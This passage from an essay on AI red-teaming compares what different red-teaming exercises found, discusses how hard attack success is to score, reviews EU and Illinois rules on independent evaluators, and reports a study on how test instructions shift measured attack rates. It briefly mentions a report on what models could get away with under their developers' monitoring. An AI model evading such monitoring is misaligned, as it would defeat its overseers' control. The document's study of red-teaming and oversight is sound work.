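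Differences between whole exercises are larger than any between groups of attackers in STAR. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 study and a 2023 public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, into 20 topics. They did the same with real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. The table gives the share of each set that fell under five of those topics.

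| Topic | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON contest | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |

Participants in each exercise mostly found the kinds of problems they were looking for. STAR instructed its red-teamers to target race and gender, while hackers at a convention tried to extract private data. All three exercises almost entirely missed the two topics that made up over 40% of users' complaints. The comparison is rough because the models differed, and users of the real product could do things that STAR's red-teamers couldn't, such as upload documents. But it supports the recommendation in *Reality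 Check* (2025) to include members of the public, because they may reveal everyday failures that experts don't anticipate.

Direct comparisons between experts and amateurs attacking the same model are hard to find. The argument for using experts rests mainly on cases like Anthropic's, where a crowd left whole areas untested, and on the need for someone who can tell whether an attack worked.

Even ordinary attacks can be hard to score. When three reviewers and the original attacker rated the success of 1,000 of Anthropic's attacks on a five-point scale, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to a yes or no. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight methods of judging harm on identical outputs and found that the choice of method and cutoff changed the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models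 looked safer. Scoring is harder still on technical subjects because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, people without training may be unable to tell whether an answer about a reactor or a software exploit could do real harm. A laboratory therefore needs to vet the people who judge attacks as carefully as the people who carry them out.

### Who counts as qualified and independent in law

Until recently, companies could decide for themselves whom to call an independent evaluator. Rules in Europe and Illinois now limit that freedom slightly.

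Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the working groups that drafted the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may still influence what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

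Companies that sign the chapter must have independent outside evaluators test their models. The entry on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. One applies if the company can show, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. This avoids repeated work, but it relies partly on standard tests, which red-teamers are supposed to go beyond.

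The other exemption applies if the company can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so some companies may fail to find an evaluator even if they offer reasonable terms. But a company could also fail because it offered too little money, too little time or unacceptable confidentiality terms. To tell the difference, a regulator would have to see whom the company approached and what it offered them.

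From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety, and must follow accepted auditing standards. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

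Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the developer may pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the most direct financial pressure, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason not to upset the client.

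According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer publishes only a high-level summary. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

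The auditor's job is also narrow. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not whether the model is dangerous or the safeguards are adequate. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. The European evaluators have to test the model itself, which calls for people more like the virologists and hackers whom laboratories recruit as red-teamers. Someone well qualified for one of these jobs may be unsuited to the other.

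### Evaluators inside the laboratory

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading laboratories. These evaluators could examine a model during development instead of waiting for the company to send it out.

According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic for a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The report covered what new models could get away with inside the companies that build them, a risk that is hard to assess without knowing how those companies monitor their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also cooperated with the research.

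Because such arrangements are voluntary, a company can refuse the next visit if it dislikes the last report. A legal right of entry would remove that threat, but lawmakers would still have to decide who selects and pays the evaluators. If the company does both, evaluators inside the laboratory may come to resemble its own staff. A regulator could appoint them and charge the companies a fee, but it would struggle to find enough qualified people. Kennedy and colleagues note that most people who can do expert testing on a large scale already work for AI laboratories. Hiring only people with no past connection to the industry would protect independence but exclude many of the most skilled candidates, so a waiting period and full disclosure of past employers would probably work better.

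A company can also influence independent testers through the instructions it gives them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions to produce 45 versions, which named the target harm broadly, fairly specifically or very specifically. An AI attacker used each version to write 100 attacks, and the researchers tried every attack on five models, for a total of 22,500 trials.

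Very broad and very specific instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that defined the harm did worse. The researchers didn't vary examples and definitions one at a time, and all the versions came from five originals, so other differences between the originals may explain those two results. The attacker was also an AI, and people may respond to instructions differently. Still, its abilities stayed the same throughout, so a company could make its model look safer by giving equally skilled testers a less effective brief.

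Feffer and colleagues want organizations to publish the instructions along with the results. For dangerous subjects, a company could publish the general scope and show the full text to a regulator. Letting testers spend part of their time on whatever worries them most would also help. Ahmad and colleagues say OpenAI often gives red-teamers this freedom when it is looking for new risks.

A laboratory has good reasons to control who sees an unreleased model and to keep working attacks secret, but these don't require it to choose the evaluators, write their instructions or decide whether their conclusions become public. An outside body could do those things, while the laboratory checked identities and reviewed reports only for dangerous details. This would be slower than letting the laboratory run everything, and a few leaks would be likely, but readers would have much more reason to believe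 a report that found nothing wrong.
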